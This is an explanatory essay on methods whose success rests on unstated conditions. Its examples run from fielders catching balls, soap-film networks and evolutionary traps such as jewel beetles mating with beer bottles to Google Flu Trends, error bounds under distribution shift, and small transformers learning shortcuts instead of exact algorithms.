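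The rule can also mislead a fielder who is fast enough. McLeod and Dienes require the ball to keep moving horizontally towards the fielder, which some very high balls in baseball don't do. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) describes how a ball hit almost straight up with strong backspin can curve back on itself near the top of its flight, sometimes in a loop. Fielders who respond to the changing angle run one way and then the other, even when the ball comes down close to where they started. *Paradoxical popups* supports the rule for ordinary balls and cites evidence from dogs catching Frisbees and from mobile robots.

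Balls hit to one side require another rule for sideways movement, and researchers disagree about what it is. The fielder also has to keep watching the ball. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (2014) describes an opposing view that fielders like the baseball player Willie Mays look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. Mays made his most famous catch, in 1954, after a long run with his back to the infield. A fielder who looks away from the ball for part of its flight has to predict its path somehow.

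### Evidence for prediction

In an experiment announced by Brown University (2010), volunteers chased computer-generated balls in virtual reality. The researchers concluded that prediction had little to do with catching and that optical acceleration cancellation best explained the results. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, also used virtual reality but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a fielder who predicts well and one who follows the gaze rule take almost the same path under normal gravity, so the two are hard to tell apart in the usual experiments. They therefore made gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker.

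In their model, a fielder estimates how long the ball will stay up from its known size *s*, the angle θ that it takes up in the field of view, and the speed γ̇ at which it rises in view. At the start of the flight, with angles in radians, the estimate is

*T* = 2*s*γ̇ / *g*θ.

Here *s*/θ is the distance to the ball, and multiplying it by γ̇ gives the ball's upward speed. Doubling that speed and dividing by *g* gives the time until the ball comes down. If gravity is 10 per cent stronger than the fielder assumes, the estimate is 10 per cent too long. A fielder who relies only on how the angles change doesn't need to assume a value for gravity.

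The paths of the eleven people in the analysis changed with gravity much as the predictive model implied. The gaze rule fitted less well, even after the researchers added adjustable terms. In the best fit, people gave Earth's gravity a weight of 19 per cent and the simulated gravity 81 per cent.

This is good evidence that people can use knowledge of gravity when they move to intercept a ball, which makes the strongest version of Gigerenzer's reply doubtful. It is weaker evidence about outfielders, because the participants had to move only 3 metres, the virtual ball met no air resistance, and it disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, which may have encouraged them to predict. The model also updates its estimates as the fielder runs, so it doesn't require a one-off calculation at the start.

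Chasing a moving target and predicting where it will be may be good answers to slightly different problems. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best way for an idealised pursuer to reach a target moving at constant velocity. Depending on what is penalised, the best path ranges from heading straight for the target's predicted position to moving towards its current one. Adding a penalty for being far from the target along the way shifts the best path towards chasing. A pursuer that seems too simple to make predictions may therefore be following the optimal policy for the penalties it faces.

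### Soap films between pegs

People have also credited soap films with solving a mathematical problem. The Steiner tree problem is to connect a set of points by the shortest possible network of lines, which may meet at extra junctions. Three sides of a 1-metre square connect its four corners with 3 metres of line. The two diagonals need about 2.83 metres, and the shortest network, which has two extra junctions, needs about 2.73 metres. Finding the shortest network is NP-hard in general.

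Soap film can be used to look for the shortest network connecting a set of points. Someone places a peg at each point between two parallel glass plates, dips the plates in soapy water and lifts them out. A film stretches between the pegs, and surface tension pulls it towards a smaller area. Since the gap between the plates is the same everywhere, a smaller area means a shorter network. In *P=NP* (2004), Bringsjord and Taylor argued that soap films find the shortest network quickly and that an ordinary computer can simulate a soap film without too much delay. They concluded that a computer could solve this NP-hard problem quickly and exactly, and could therefore do the same for every problem whose answers it can check quickly.

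The weak step is the claim that the film finds the shortest network. Surface tension shortens a film by small movements, so the film can come to rest wherever no small movement would shorten it further. Four pegs at the corners of a 4-by-3 centimetre rectangle allow two such arrangements, each with two junctions where three lines meet at equal angles. The total length is 4 + 3√3, or about 9.2 centimetres, if the line between the junctions runs parallel to the long sides, and 3 + 4√3, or about 9.9 centimetres, if it runs parallel to the short sides. To get from the longer arrangement to the shorter one, the film would first have to stretch. Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), compares this to a rock that stays in a mountain crevice because it would have to roll up before it could reach a lower place.

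When someone in an online discussion challenged sceptics to cite an experiment, Aaronson did one himself with glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap. He used mostly instances with three to seven pegs. With three or four, the film usually formed the shortest network, but not always, and with more pegs it did worse. Dipping the same pegs again could give an entirely different network. Some films enclosed triangular bubbles, which a shortest network never contains, and some failed to connect all the pegs. A few started in a poor arrangement and improved slowly, sometimes taking around ten seconds even with four or five pegs.

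Aaronson's trials were informal, and he gives no counts. He acknowledges that badly placed pegs or his own hands could explain some of the failures, though hardly the triangles. But Bringsjord and Taylor's argument depends on the film succeeding every time, and the mechanism gives no reason to expect that. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) claims that the method works with fewer than five points and fails with ten or more. Aaronson's trials and the rectangle suggest that it can fail with fewer than five points too.

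Soap films could still make a reasonable heuristic. Someone could dip the pegs twenty times, discard any film that left a peg unconnected, measure the rest and keep the shortest. As with a vertex cover, it would be easy to check that the result was within a set limit, but not that it was the shortest possible.

### Two readings of "as if"

When Dawkins says that a catcher behaves as if he had solved equations, he may mean only that the catcher ends up where the equations would have sent him. The economist Milton Friedman defended such statements with the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming he knows the mathematics of the table. Simon called behaviour substantively rational if it suits the person's goals in the circumstances, however the person arrived at it. He contrasted this with procedural rationality, which concerns how people decide. In his 1978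 Nobel lecture, Simon criticised economists who had excluded the study of actual decision making from their subject.

There are good reasons to judge a solution by its results. An exact solution has to be right on every instance, but it can use any method to get there. A fielder who could catch every ball that a perfect predictor could catch would have solved the problem of catching, even if he used the gaze rule.

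But "every instance" is a strong condition, and the examples meet it only in part. For most balls hit towards him, a good fielder does as well as someone who has solved the equations. If he has only the gaze rule, though, he can't say where the ball will land or decide in advance whether to give up, and he may run back and forth under a looping pop-up. The soap film sometimes settles in a network that is too long, so its results are enough to show that it fails the condition, whether or not it calculated anything.

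Dawkins's remark about something functionally equivalent to a calculation is a claim about method, and such claims are harder to test. Even the gaze rule is partly an "as if" description, because McLeod and Dienes's films show what fielders keep steady but not how they do it. McLeod and Dienes doubted that the brain represents the acceleration of a tangent. They suggested that fielders might instead let the angle of their gaze grow more and more slowly as it gets larger, which would produce the same running.

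The method is still worth knowing, because nobody can observe the results on every instance. Under normal gravity, a predictor and a follower of the gaze rule would look almost the same on video, and only someone who had worked out both methods would have thought to change gravity to tell them apart. Someone who has seen soap films only with three pegs might reasonably expect one to work with thirty, unless they know that surface tension makes only small improvements.

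## Success that depends on unstated conditions

Most people learn that every year divisible by four is a leap year. The rule is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 2100, because in the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A teacher who states those dates along with the rule has given an exact solution for that period. A programmer might build the same rule into a clock without stating the dates or making the clock check them. That clock will be right until the end of February 2100 and then show the wrong date.

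The clock's rule is an adaptation, a method whose success depends on a condition that the problem statement omits and the method does not check. An adaptation can be perfect while its condition holds, but nothing limits its errors once the condition fails. An approximation with a guarantee, such as the edge-picking method for vertex cover, may do worse under ordinary conditions, but there is a limit to how badly it can do.

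Whether a method is an adaptation depends on the problem as well as the method. The leap-year rule solves the problem "Which years from 1901 to 2099 are leap years?" but is an adaptation for "Which years are leap years?" The word comes from biology, where it means a trait that natural selection favoured because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. Selection can respond only to conditions that organisms have met, so many biological adaptations are also adaptations in this narrower sense.

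### Traits as solutions

Biologists often describe a trait as the solution to a problem that existed in the environment before the trait evolved. The geneticist Richard Lewontin described this view in *Adaptation* (1978) before arguing against it. On this view, birds solved the problem of flight when their forelimbs became wings, their bones became lighter and their breastbones grew large enough to anchor the flight muscles. Penguins then solved the problem of life in the sea when their wings became flippers.

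Lewontin objected that the problem an organism is said to solve does not exist before the organism does. An organism's niche is its surroundings and way of life, and without the organism there are endless ways to divide the world into niches. No snake lives by eating grass, for example, but it would be odd to call grass-eating snakes a solution that evolution has failed to find. Space scientists met the same difficulty when they looked for life on Mars. Their probes had to put Martian soil into a nutrient broth suited to microbes from Earth, so they could detect only life with similar needs.

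Organisms also help make the conditions they live in. Trees change the soil by dropping leaves and putting down roots. Dried grass is part of the niche of the phoebe, a small American bird, only because the phoebe builds its nest with it. Lewontin argued that if biologists can define a niche only by looking at its occupant, then every organism already fits its niche and evolution has no problem left to solve. This success is empty, like that of a tenant who lowers her standard until the flat she has found meets it.

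Even with the environment fixed, it can be hard to say which problem a trait solves. Female green turtles dig nests with their flippers, but only because they have nothing better to dig with. Longer legs might help a zebra escape from lions, but if zebras die mainly from lack of food, the extra speed doesn't address the main threat to their survival. Some apparent traits may not need such an explanation. The human chin sticks out because two parts of the jaw shrank at different rates. *Adaptationism*, a handbook chapter on the debate, traces much of it to a paper in which Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould complained that biologists treated organisms as patchworks of separate solutions.

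Lewontin also showed that selection can favour a trait without improving anything obvious. In his example, a population of 100 insects has only enough food for 100. A mutation doubles the number of eggs its bearers lay but does not help them find or use food. The mutants take over, but there are still 100 adults. The only difference is that twice as many young die before they grow up.

### The adaptationist reply

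Lewontin claimed that Darwin's theory "depends absolutely on the problem preexisting the solution". Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, accept that organisms change the problems they face, but deny that this undermines the theory. Darwin himself wrote a book about one such case, how earthworms alter the soil they live in. Fromhage and Houston argue that selection needs only a standard for what counts as better, and that this standard can stay the same while the surroundings change. They propose counting an individual's offspring, weighting each by its expected contribution to later generations. By this standard, sharp eyesight and fast reflexes may keep helping a predator even when the temperature changes a lot.

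In their beaver example, building a dam helps a beaver only where there is no dam yet, though the pond it creates may make it look as though the animal has fitted the environment to itself. If people filled the landscape with dams and ponds, building more would be a waste of effort, and selection would probably work against the ability. An undammed creek is therefore a problem that exists before the dam, even if earlier beavers shaped the valley. Similarly, a cheetah that got all its meat from people would have no use for its speed.

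Lewontin did not want to give up the idea of adaptation. He granted that moving through water is a real problem, and that fish, whales, penguins and sea snakes have solved it in much the same way, although they belong to separate evolutionary lines. An engineer can state this problem from the physics of water without mentioning any of those animals. The word "solve" seems to apply only when people can state the problem without describing the solution, even if the problem is no older than the solution. Living exactly as a beaver lives does not qualify, because stating it requires describing the beaver.

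Fromhage and Houston's standard is useful for judging which of two beavers in the same valley does better under present conditions, but possibly neither would do well if those conditions changed.

### Jewel beetles and beer bottles

*Julodimorpha bakewelli* is a glossy, golden-brown beetle about 4 centimetres long that lives in the dry parts of Australia. The females are large and cannot fly, so the males search for them by flying a metre or two above the ground. Crew's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts how the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males land on discarded beer bottles and try to mate with them in Dongara, Western Australia, in September 1981. The bottles were short 375-millilitre "stubbies", and when the two men looked around, they found only one without a beetle.

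Gwynne and Rentz then laid four beer bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, male beetles had come to two of them, and the researchers later saw four more males climb onto the bottles. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), they suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to the light reflected from small bumps on it. A female's wing cases are a similar colour, and their tiny pits reflect light in a similar way. The beer itself did not attract the males. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*.

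The males therefore seem to follow a rule such as "mate with anything large, brown and shiny that glitters in this way". Before people brought bottles, probably only females in the bush looked like that, and a male who stopped to check might have lost a female to a rival. The only condition the rule left out was that such objects were always beetles, and nothing in a male's behaviour checks this, even after he lands. Gwynne and Rentz found that males stayed on the bottles until someone removed them. Some fell off with heat exhaustion. Ants were biting one male's exposed genitals, and a dead male covered in ants lay about an inch from the same bottle.

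Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call such a situation an evolutionary trap. An animal relies on a cue that once went with a good outcome but no longer does. In the worst cases, the most harmful option carries the cues that once went with the greatest benefit, so animals prefer it (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019). A stubbie is larger than any female and at least as shiny, which may be why males find it so attractive. How much the bottles harmed the species is unknown. Scientific American noted in 2011 that nobody had studied their effect on the population, and most of the bush has no bottles in it.

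Beetles seem to take less interest in newer bottles, which are mostly darker and lack the bumps, but this doesn't mean the males have a better rule. In 2015, rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males of the same genus trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment.

Climate change can create a trap by altering conditions that animals already respond to. Lake sturgeon use water temperature and the phases of the moon to decide when to spawn. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* (2026) reports that their spawning dates have shifted over the decades, and links the changed conditions to lower survival among young fish in experiments with predators.

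Other organisms can also exploit a rule. Australian tongue orchids imitate the smell and appearance of female wasps, and males carry pollen from flower to flower while trying to mate with them. *Nature mimics* (Williams, 2011) reports that some males waste sperm on the flowers and ignore real females nearby. An orchid that fools more wasps spreads more pollen, so selection improves the imitation, much as spammers improve their messages. Most wasps rarely meet these orchids, so selection does little to make them more careful.

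### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google introduced Google Flu Trends, a service that used internet searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already published these numbers, but typically about two weeks late, while Google could count searches within a day.

The makers of Flu Trends compared the weekly popularity of each of 50 million common searches with 1,152 weekly CDC figures from nine regions. They ranked the searches by how closely they followed the flu, then combined them from the top of the list down until adding more stopped improving the estimates, which left them with 45. When they tested the result on figures from 2007 and 2008 that they had kept aside, its average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match in the rises and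 falls. This was an excellent result by the usual standards of machine learning.

There was already reason for caution. If just one in a million of the 50 million candidate searches happened to follow the flu closely without being related to it, there would be fifty such searches, more than the final list contained. Searches about high school basketball did fit the flu figures well, because the season falls in winter, and the makers removed them by hand. Other searches that followed winter rather than flu could easily have stayed in because they were less obvious.

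In 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, caused a pandemic that began outside the normal season. Flu Trends missed it completely, probably because the system was partly detecting winter. That had worked as long as flu arrived in winter, as it did throughout the period the makers used for fitting and testing. Testing on held-out figures from that period therefore could not reveal the weakness, just as a random split of old mail cannot show how well a spam filter will work on new mail.

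Google changed the Flu Trends method in 2009 and used the new version with few changes until October 2013. The old version had underestimated flu, but the new one overestimated it, by more than 50 per cent in the 2011–12 season. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that its estimates were more than double the CDC's. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013.

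People disagree about why Flu Trends' estimates were too high. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause than the most common explanation, which is that alarming news about flu in the winter of 2012–13 led healthy people to search for it. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting further searches, so someone who looked up flu might go on to look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it said it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase the number of flu searches without any increase in flu. The news may have contributed, but the estimates had been too high since 2011, and Flu Trends had handled earlier scares reasonably well, including the one over bird flu in 2005 and 2006.

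The timing fits the first change better, because the long run of overestimates began two months after it and six months before the second. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. But this evidence is indirect. Google never published the 45 searches, so outside researchers could not test how each change had affected them. If the explanation is right, Lewontin's point about organisms and their surroundings applies here too, because one group of Google engineers was changing the behaviour that another group's estimates relied on.

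### A simpler rule that did better

A projection from the CDC's latest figures alone was more accurate than Flu Trends, even when those figures were three weeks old. A fuller comparison, on weeks not used to fit the models, gives the average size of the error in percentage points of all doctor visits.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures, adjusted for the time of year | 0.311 |
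| Both together, corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors | 0.232 |

The simpler method also depends on an unstated condition, that flu changes fairly smoothly from week to week. It would be slow to detect a sudden outbreak, and early warning was the main reason for building Flu Trends. But each new CDC figure corrects the simpler method's estimates, and Flu Trends had no such correction. The previous week's error and the season both helped predict the error in a Flu Trends estimate, so anyone comparing its estimates with the CDC's could have removed a large part of the error.

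The last row of the table shows that the searches contained useful information about flu. Flu Trends used it poorly because its makers treated the link between searches and illness as fixed.

### The error bound under distribution shift

A change in the mix of cases can do only limited harm if the correct answers stay the same. Suppose a spam filter is wrong on 2 of every 100 messages, and spammers then replace 30 of them with messages of other kinds. The filter makes at most 2 errors on the 70 old messages that remain and at most 30 on the new ones, for a total of no more than 32.

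The same reasoning works for any method and any mix. Let ε be the old error rate and let *d* be the share of the total probability that moved from some cases to others. Then

new error rate ≤ ε + *d*.

This is because neither the filter nor the correct answers have changed, so the filter is wrong on the same set of possible messages as before. That set had probability ε, and it can gain at most *d*, the share of probability that moved. If 30 per cent of the probability moves, an error rate of 2 per cent can therefore rise to at most 32 per cent. It may also stay at 2 per cent if the filter is equally accurate on the new messages, or fall to zero if the messages it got wrong are among those that disappeared.

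The bound can turn an adaptation into an approximation with a guarantee. If the owner of the filter can promise that no more than 3 per cent of the mail will be of new kinds, the filter's error rate cannot rise above 5 per cent. The condition is then part of the problem statement. Without such a promise the bound is of little help. The worst case is a particular concern with spam, because spammers keep the new messages that get past the filter and drop the rest.

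### When the correct answers change

The correct answers can change too, as with the trade newsletter that someone no longer wants after changing jobs. If *c* is the share of the new mail for which the correct answer has changed, the bound becomes

new error rate ≤ ε + *d* + *c*,

because the filter can be wrong now only if it would have been wrong by the old answers or if the answer has changed. If the mix of mail stays the same and the correct answer changes for 10 per cent of it, an error rate of 2 per cent can rise to 12 per cent. In the extreme case, every wanted message becomes unwanted and every unwanted message becomes wanted. The error rate then jumps from 2 to 98 per cent, although the messages themselves look no different.

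The two kinds of change also call for different checks. The filter's maker can estimate *d* by comparing old and new messages without knowing which are spam, although this is difficult when messages differ in many ways. To estimate *c*, someone has to find out which new messages are spam, because the messages alone don't show whether people have changed their minds about what counts as spam.

Whether the mix of cases or the correct response has changed can depend on how one describes a case. If a case is an object on the ground, the arrival of bottles changed the mix but not the correct response to a female or a bottle. But a male beetle can only go by what he sees, and the correct response to something brown and glittering has changed because it used to be a female and may now be a bottle. If he also used a cue that bottles lack, such as movement, bottles would simply be a new kind of case.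 In Flu Trends, too, the same number of searches came to indicate less flu, but data on which searches Google itself had suggested might have helped to distinguish the new cases from the old.

Paul Valiant's *Evolvability of Real Functions* (2014) studies evolution in the same terms, building on Leslie Valiant's model, in which DNA encodes a rule for responding to situations. The environment supplies situations from some distribution, and each situation has a best response. Creatures whose responses are closer to the best leave more offspring, which inherit the rule with small random changes. Paul Valiant proves that evolution can efficiently find a good approximation to certain simple rules, whatever the distribution is. But he considers a period short enough for the environment to stay fixed, so his result does not cover a change like the arrival of bottles in the beetles' environment.

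### Relearning after a change

A rule that fails after a change can often be replaced by a better one. For a species, this happens through natural selection, which is slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives a standard formula for the number of generations that a helpful mutation takes to spread through a population of *N*:

2 ln *N* / *s*,

where *s* is the advantage it gives. If its bearers have 3 per cent more offspring than others, a mutation needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. With one generation a year, this would take nearly eight centuries. It also has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all, because most new mutations disappear by accident while they are still rare.

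Selection should work faster when a trap is very harmful. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* cites a study of city moths that have evolved a weaker response to artificial light. But it also says that a trap may persist even as a population collapses, if the animals' response to the cue is too firmly fixed. Many water insects, for example, find water by the way it polarises light. Asphalt polarises light similarly, so insects that fly towards the lamps on a bridge may lay their eggs on the road. People have dealt with this by putting lamps near the water's surface, which attract the insects back to it. The insects still follow the same rule, but it works again because the conditions suit it.

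Over longer periods, species may do little more than keep up with changes in their environment. Lewontin describes the biologist Leigh Van Valen's data on how long groups of marine animals had survived. If selection kept improving the fit between organisms and their surroundings, groups that had already lasted a long time should be less likely to die out, but the risk seemed to depend on the type of animal and not on how long the group had existed. Van Valen proposed that the environment keeps getting worse for organisms and that selection only restores what they have lost. He named this explanation after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The data might also fit other explanations, such as disasters that strike old and new groups alike. Either way, they suggest that surviving many changes does not guarantee that a group will survive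 the next one.

Software can relearn much faster, but the result still depends on how often things change. Suppose that every change raises a spam filter's error rate from 2 to 32 per cent, and that it takes 10 days to collect new examples and bring the rate back down. If changes come 100 days apart, the average error rate is

(10 × 32 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 5 per cent.

If they come 20 days apart, it is 17 per cent. If they come every 10 days, the filter never recovers. The filter and the relearning procedure are the same in all three cases, so how well they work together depends on the pace of change.

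### Whether relearning solves the problem

Each new version of the filter is an adaptation to the latest mail and is likely to fail when the mail changes again. The procedure that produces these versions is also a method, and it can be judged separately. "Keep the average error rate below 6 per cent, provided that changes come at least 100 days apart and raise the error rate to no more than 32 per cent" is a well-defined problem. If relearning always takes 10 days or less and restores a rate of 2 per cent, the procedure solves it, even though no single version of the filter does. If nobody states how often changes may come, the procedure is itself an adaptation to a slowly changing world.

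A learner can also check for change. *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* (2026) models an animal that learns which foods are worth eating and then stops paying attention to the choice. When it enters a new environment, it notices a cue, discards what it has learned and starts again. Such a cue may be easy to detect when the animal moves to a different place or the season changes. Because this learner checks the condition on which its habits depend, they are no longer adaptations in the strict sense. But the main results assume that the cue is almost perfectly reliable, and an animal that relied on it would do badly if the environment changed without it. The paper also tests a version in which the animal starts again when its recent rewards fall too low. This requires no cue, but the animal must first get poor rewards for a while.

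To relearn, a system also needs a way to find out the correct answers. Regret bounds, which compare a learner with the best fixed rule, assume that the learner finds out after each round how every rule did. Spam filters can get this information when users mark messages as unwanted. The male beetle on a bottle gets no feedback he can use, and he stays there until the heat or the ants stop him.

Google's engineers used the CDC's weekly figures to revise Flu Trends after it missed the 2009 pandemic. If anything solved the continuing problem of estimating flu, it would have to be the whole arrangement of searches, engineers and doctors' reports, not the list of 45 searches alone. Flu Trends depended most on the doctors' reports. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015, while the CDC kept counting visits to the doctor.

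## Networks that reach the same score by different methods

Outsiders could test the estimates of Google Flu Trends but could not examine its method. With small neural networks, researchers can do both. They can choose a problem with a known exact solution, train a network on it, and check whether the network learned that solution or a shortcut. A shortcut is a simpler method that gives right answers only because of some regularity in the training examples, so it is an adaptation.

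The networks in these experiments are transformers, the kind used in large language models. A transformer turns each item of its input, such as a word or a number, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from the other items into each list, in proportions that the network calculates from the lists. Most transformers then process each list separately before the next layer.

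### Connected points in a graph

Two points in a graph are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to report which pairs of points in a 20-point graph are connected. They made the training graphs at random, joining each pair of points with probability 0.08, so a point had about one and a half edges on average. They counted a graph as correct only if the network was right about every pair. On new random graphs, the networks were almost perfect.

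The researchers then tried two kinds of graph that a person could judge at a glance. One kind consisted of two separate chains of ten points each, and the other of two separate ten-point cliques, in which every point is connected to every other. The networks got nearly all of these graphs wrong. Adding layers and trying many other training settings did not help.

More testing on random graphs would not have exposed the problem, because only about one such graph in 300 million is a pair of ten-point chains. Pairs of cliques are much rarer. A network can therefore fail on every graph of both kinds and still easily meet Valiant's standard of probably approximately correct learning for random graphs. The bound on errors under distribution shift doesn't help either, because the shift moves almost all the probability to new cases.

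### Counting walks

One exact method for this problem is to count walks between points. For example, a graph might have four points, a, b, c and d, with edges a-b and b-c and no edge at d. The graph can be written as a table with a row and a column for each point, with a 1 where the two points share an edge or are the same point, and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying this table by itself as a matrix gives the number of two-step walks between each pair of points, where a step either follows an edge or stays put. Multiplying the result by the original table gives the number of three-step walks.

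| Walk | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to a | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| a to b | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| a to c | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| a to d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only two-step walk from a to c goes through b. No walk leads from a to d. In a graph with *n* points, connected points are at most *n* − 1 steps apart, so a pair is connected exactly when its entry for *n* − 1 steps is above zero.

A transformer can do much the same thing. In the simplified version that Ye and colleagues analysed, attention in effect multiplies three copies of the table the network has built so far. If that table covers walks of up to *k* steps, the new table covers walks of up to 3*k*. One layer reaches 3 steps, two reach 9, and *L* layers reach 3^*L*.

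The researchers proved that suitable parameters make *L* layers right on every graph whose connected points are at most 3^*L* steps apart. They also proved that this limit is exact if the attention parameters are never negative, because any such network fails on some graph with connected points 3^*L* + 1 steps apart. They did not impose this restriction in training, but they measured the same limits. Two-layer networks on 24-point graphs were right on more than 99 per cent of pairs up to 9 steps apart, as were three-layer networks on 64-point graphs for pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

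The ends of a ten-point chain are nine steps apart, which is just within reach of two layers. The first networks therefore failed on the chains because of what they had learned, not because they had too few layers.

### Why training favoured a shortcut

In a sparse random graph, most points with several edges belong to one large connected group. Two points with many edges each are therefore probably connected, so a network can multiply two points' edge counts to estimate whether they are connected. In a graph of two separate ten-point cliques, every point has nine edges, so a network using this shortcut predicts that all twenty points are connected, although no edge joins the two cliques.

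The trained networks mixed the two methods. Ye and colleagues showed that the parameters of their simplified transformer split approximately into two parts. One part counts walks by passing information only between neighbouring points. The other, the shortcut, adds up edges over the whole graph and ignores which points they join. The balance between them depends on the training graphs. When two connected points are more than nine steps apart, a two-layer network cannot link them by counting walks, so only the shortcut reduces the error. Disconnected graphs shift the balance towards counting walks, because the shortcut predicts connections in them that don't exist.

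If this explanation is right, the shortcut should lose its advantage when the training data excludes graphs with distances beyond the limit. The researchers trained the same standard two-layer transformer only on random graphs whose connected points were at most nine steps apart. It then also succeeded on pairs of ten-point chains and did better on cliques.

Making the training graphs even easier worsened the results. In experiments with one layer, where the limit is 3 steps, networks did best when trained on graphs with distances up to 3. Networks trained on distances only up to 2 solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones, and networks trained on distances up to 4 had trouble with both. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did little harm.

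### The range of the learned algorithm

Even a two-layer network that has learned to count walks cannot follow a path of ten steps, and a 20-point graph can contain a path of 19 steps, so the network has not solved connectivity for all 20-point graphs. It may have solved connectivity for those whose connected points are at most nine steps apart. A proof shows that the simplified network solves this narrower problem with parameters that the researchers chose by hand. For trained networks, the evidence is very high scores on several kinds of graph and a partial account of how the parameters produce those scores.

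A three-layer network can count walks of up to 27 steps, enough for every graph with up to 28 points. But it still has to learn to do so, and Ye and colleagues found that adding layers alone did not make networks learn it.

Every computer has limits, but an ordinary program that multiplies matrices normally stops with an error when a graph is too large for its memory. The network instead labels two connected points as unconnected, with no sign that the case was out of range. A user can avoid this error by measuring the distances beforehand, but that already shows which points are connected.

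### Two ways to sort a list

Networks trained on the same examples can also learn different methods. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. In one set of runs, which used numbers from 1 to 128, the networks saw the same lists in the same sequence and differed only in their random initial parameters. All learned to sort random lists of 16 perfectly.

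The researchers then switched off attention in the second layer. Some networks, which they called single-stage, still sorted perfectly. The others, which they called two-stage, got almost every list wrong. When both layers started with parameters of the same typical size, 26 of 100 networks were two-stage. These two-stage networks also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while the single-stage networks failed as the lists grew.

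To write out a sorted list, a network has to keep finding the next larger number. In a single-stage network, attention usually picks out the right number and a few slightly larger ones, and later calculations choose among them. This works while the numbers are well spread out. Sixteen numbers between 1 and 128 are about 7.6 apart on average, but 64 are only about 2 apart.

Single-stage networks also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in a jumbled order. That list has 16 numbers, like the training lists, but only about one in 10¹⁸ random lists of 16 consists of consecutive numbers. A single-stage network therefore hasn't found an exact solution even for sorting 16 numbers, despite its perfect score. Two-stage networks can sort such lists, but this doesn't prove that they can sort every list.

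The two-stage networks seem to divide the work, with the first layer mostly handling numbers that are close together and the second handling larger gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues also found signs that the first layer supplies an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search. When they forced the first layer's attention onto a chosen larger number, the second layer's attention usually went to a number between the current one and the chosen one. At eight times the training length, the first layer of a two-stage network gave substantial attention to 3.1 candidates on average, compared with 8.7 in a single-stage network.

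A slight change to the initial parameters determined which method the networks learned. Each layer's initial parameters normally had a standard deviation of 0.01. Raising this to 0.013 in the second layer made all 100 networks two-stage, and raising it to 0.012 in the first layer made all 100 single-stage. The researchers suggest that the layer with the larger initial values learns first, so when that is the first layer, it can solve the task before the second contributes.

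Using both layers does not always give a more general method. Among networks trained to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, the single-stage ones did better on longer lists. Two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest, which happens more often as lists grow, but they did better on some lists with repeated numbers. How well a method works on new inputs therefore depends on which rare cases it gets wrong and whether those cases become common.

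### More varied examples

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied how the variety of training examples affects which method a network learns. In their sequences, a special symbol, the trigger, appears twice, and the network has to predict the symbol after the second trigger, which is always the same as the one after the first. The general method is to look back for the earlier trigger and copy what came after it. Researchers call attention that does this an induction head and have found it in large language models.

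The training sequences also allowed a shortcut, because they had as many filler symbols before the first trigger as between the first answer and the second trigger. With three fillers in each place, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at 5 and the second trigger at 9. A network can copy the answer from the halfway position, (9 + 1)/2 = 5, without finding the first trigger. In the test sequences, the two stretches of filler had different lengths, so the answer was not at the halfway position.

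If every training sequence has three fillers in each place, the shortcut consists of a single link, from position 9 to position 5. If the number varies from 3 to 8, the network needs six such links, the last from 19 to 10, and each gets only part of the training. The general method is the same in every sequence, so variety doesn't weaken it. Kawata and colleagues measure the advantage of the shortcut with a ratio. If *q*ₗ is the share of training sequences with *l* fillers in each place, the ratio is

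*R* = (largest value of *q*ₗ/*l*) / (sum of all values of *q*ₗ/*l*).

It equals 1 if all sequences have three fillers and about 0.27 if sequences with 3 to 8 fillers are equally common. It is about 0.20 if the range is 10 to 15 fillers, so longer sequences help even when the number of different lengths stays the same.

The paper proves that a one-layer transformer learns the general method if *R* is low enough and fails on some test sequences if *R* is too high. The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of different trigger symbols. The network has to learn to look back for each trigger, so when there are more triggers, each gets less training and the data must be more varied to compensate.

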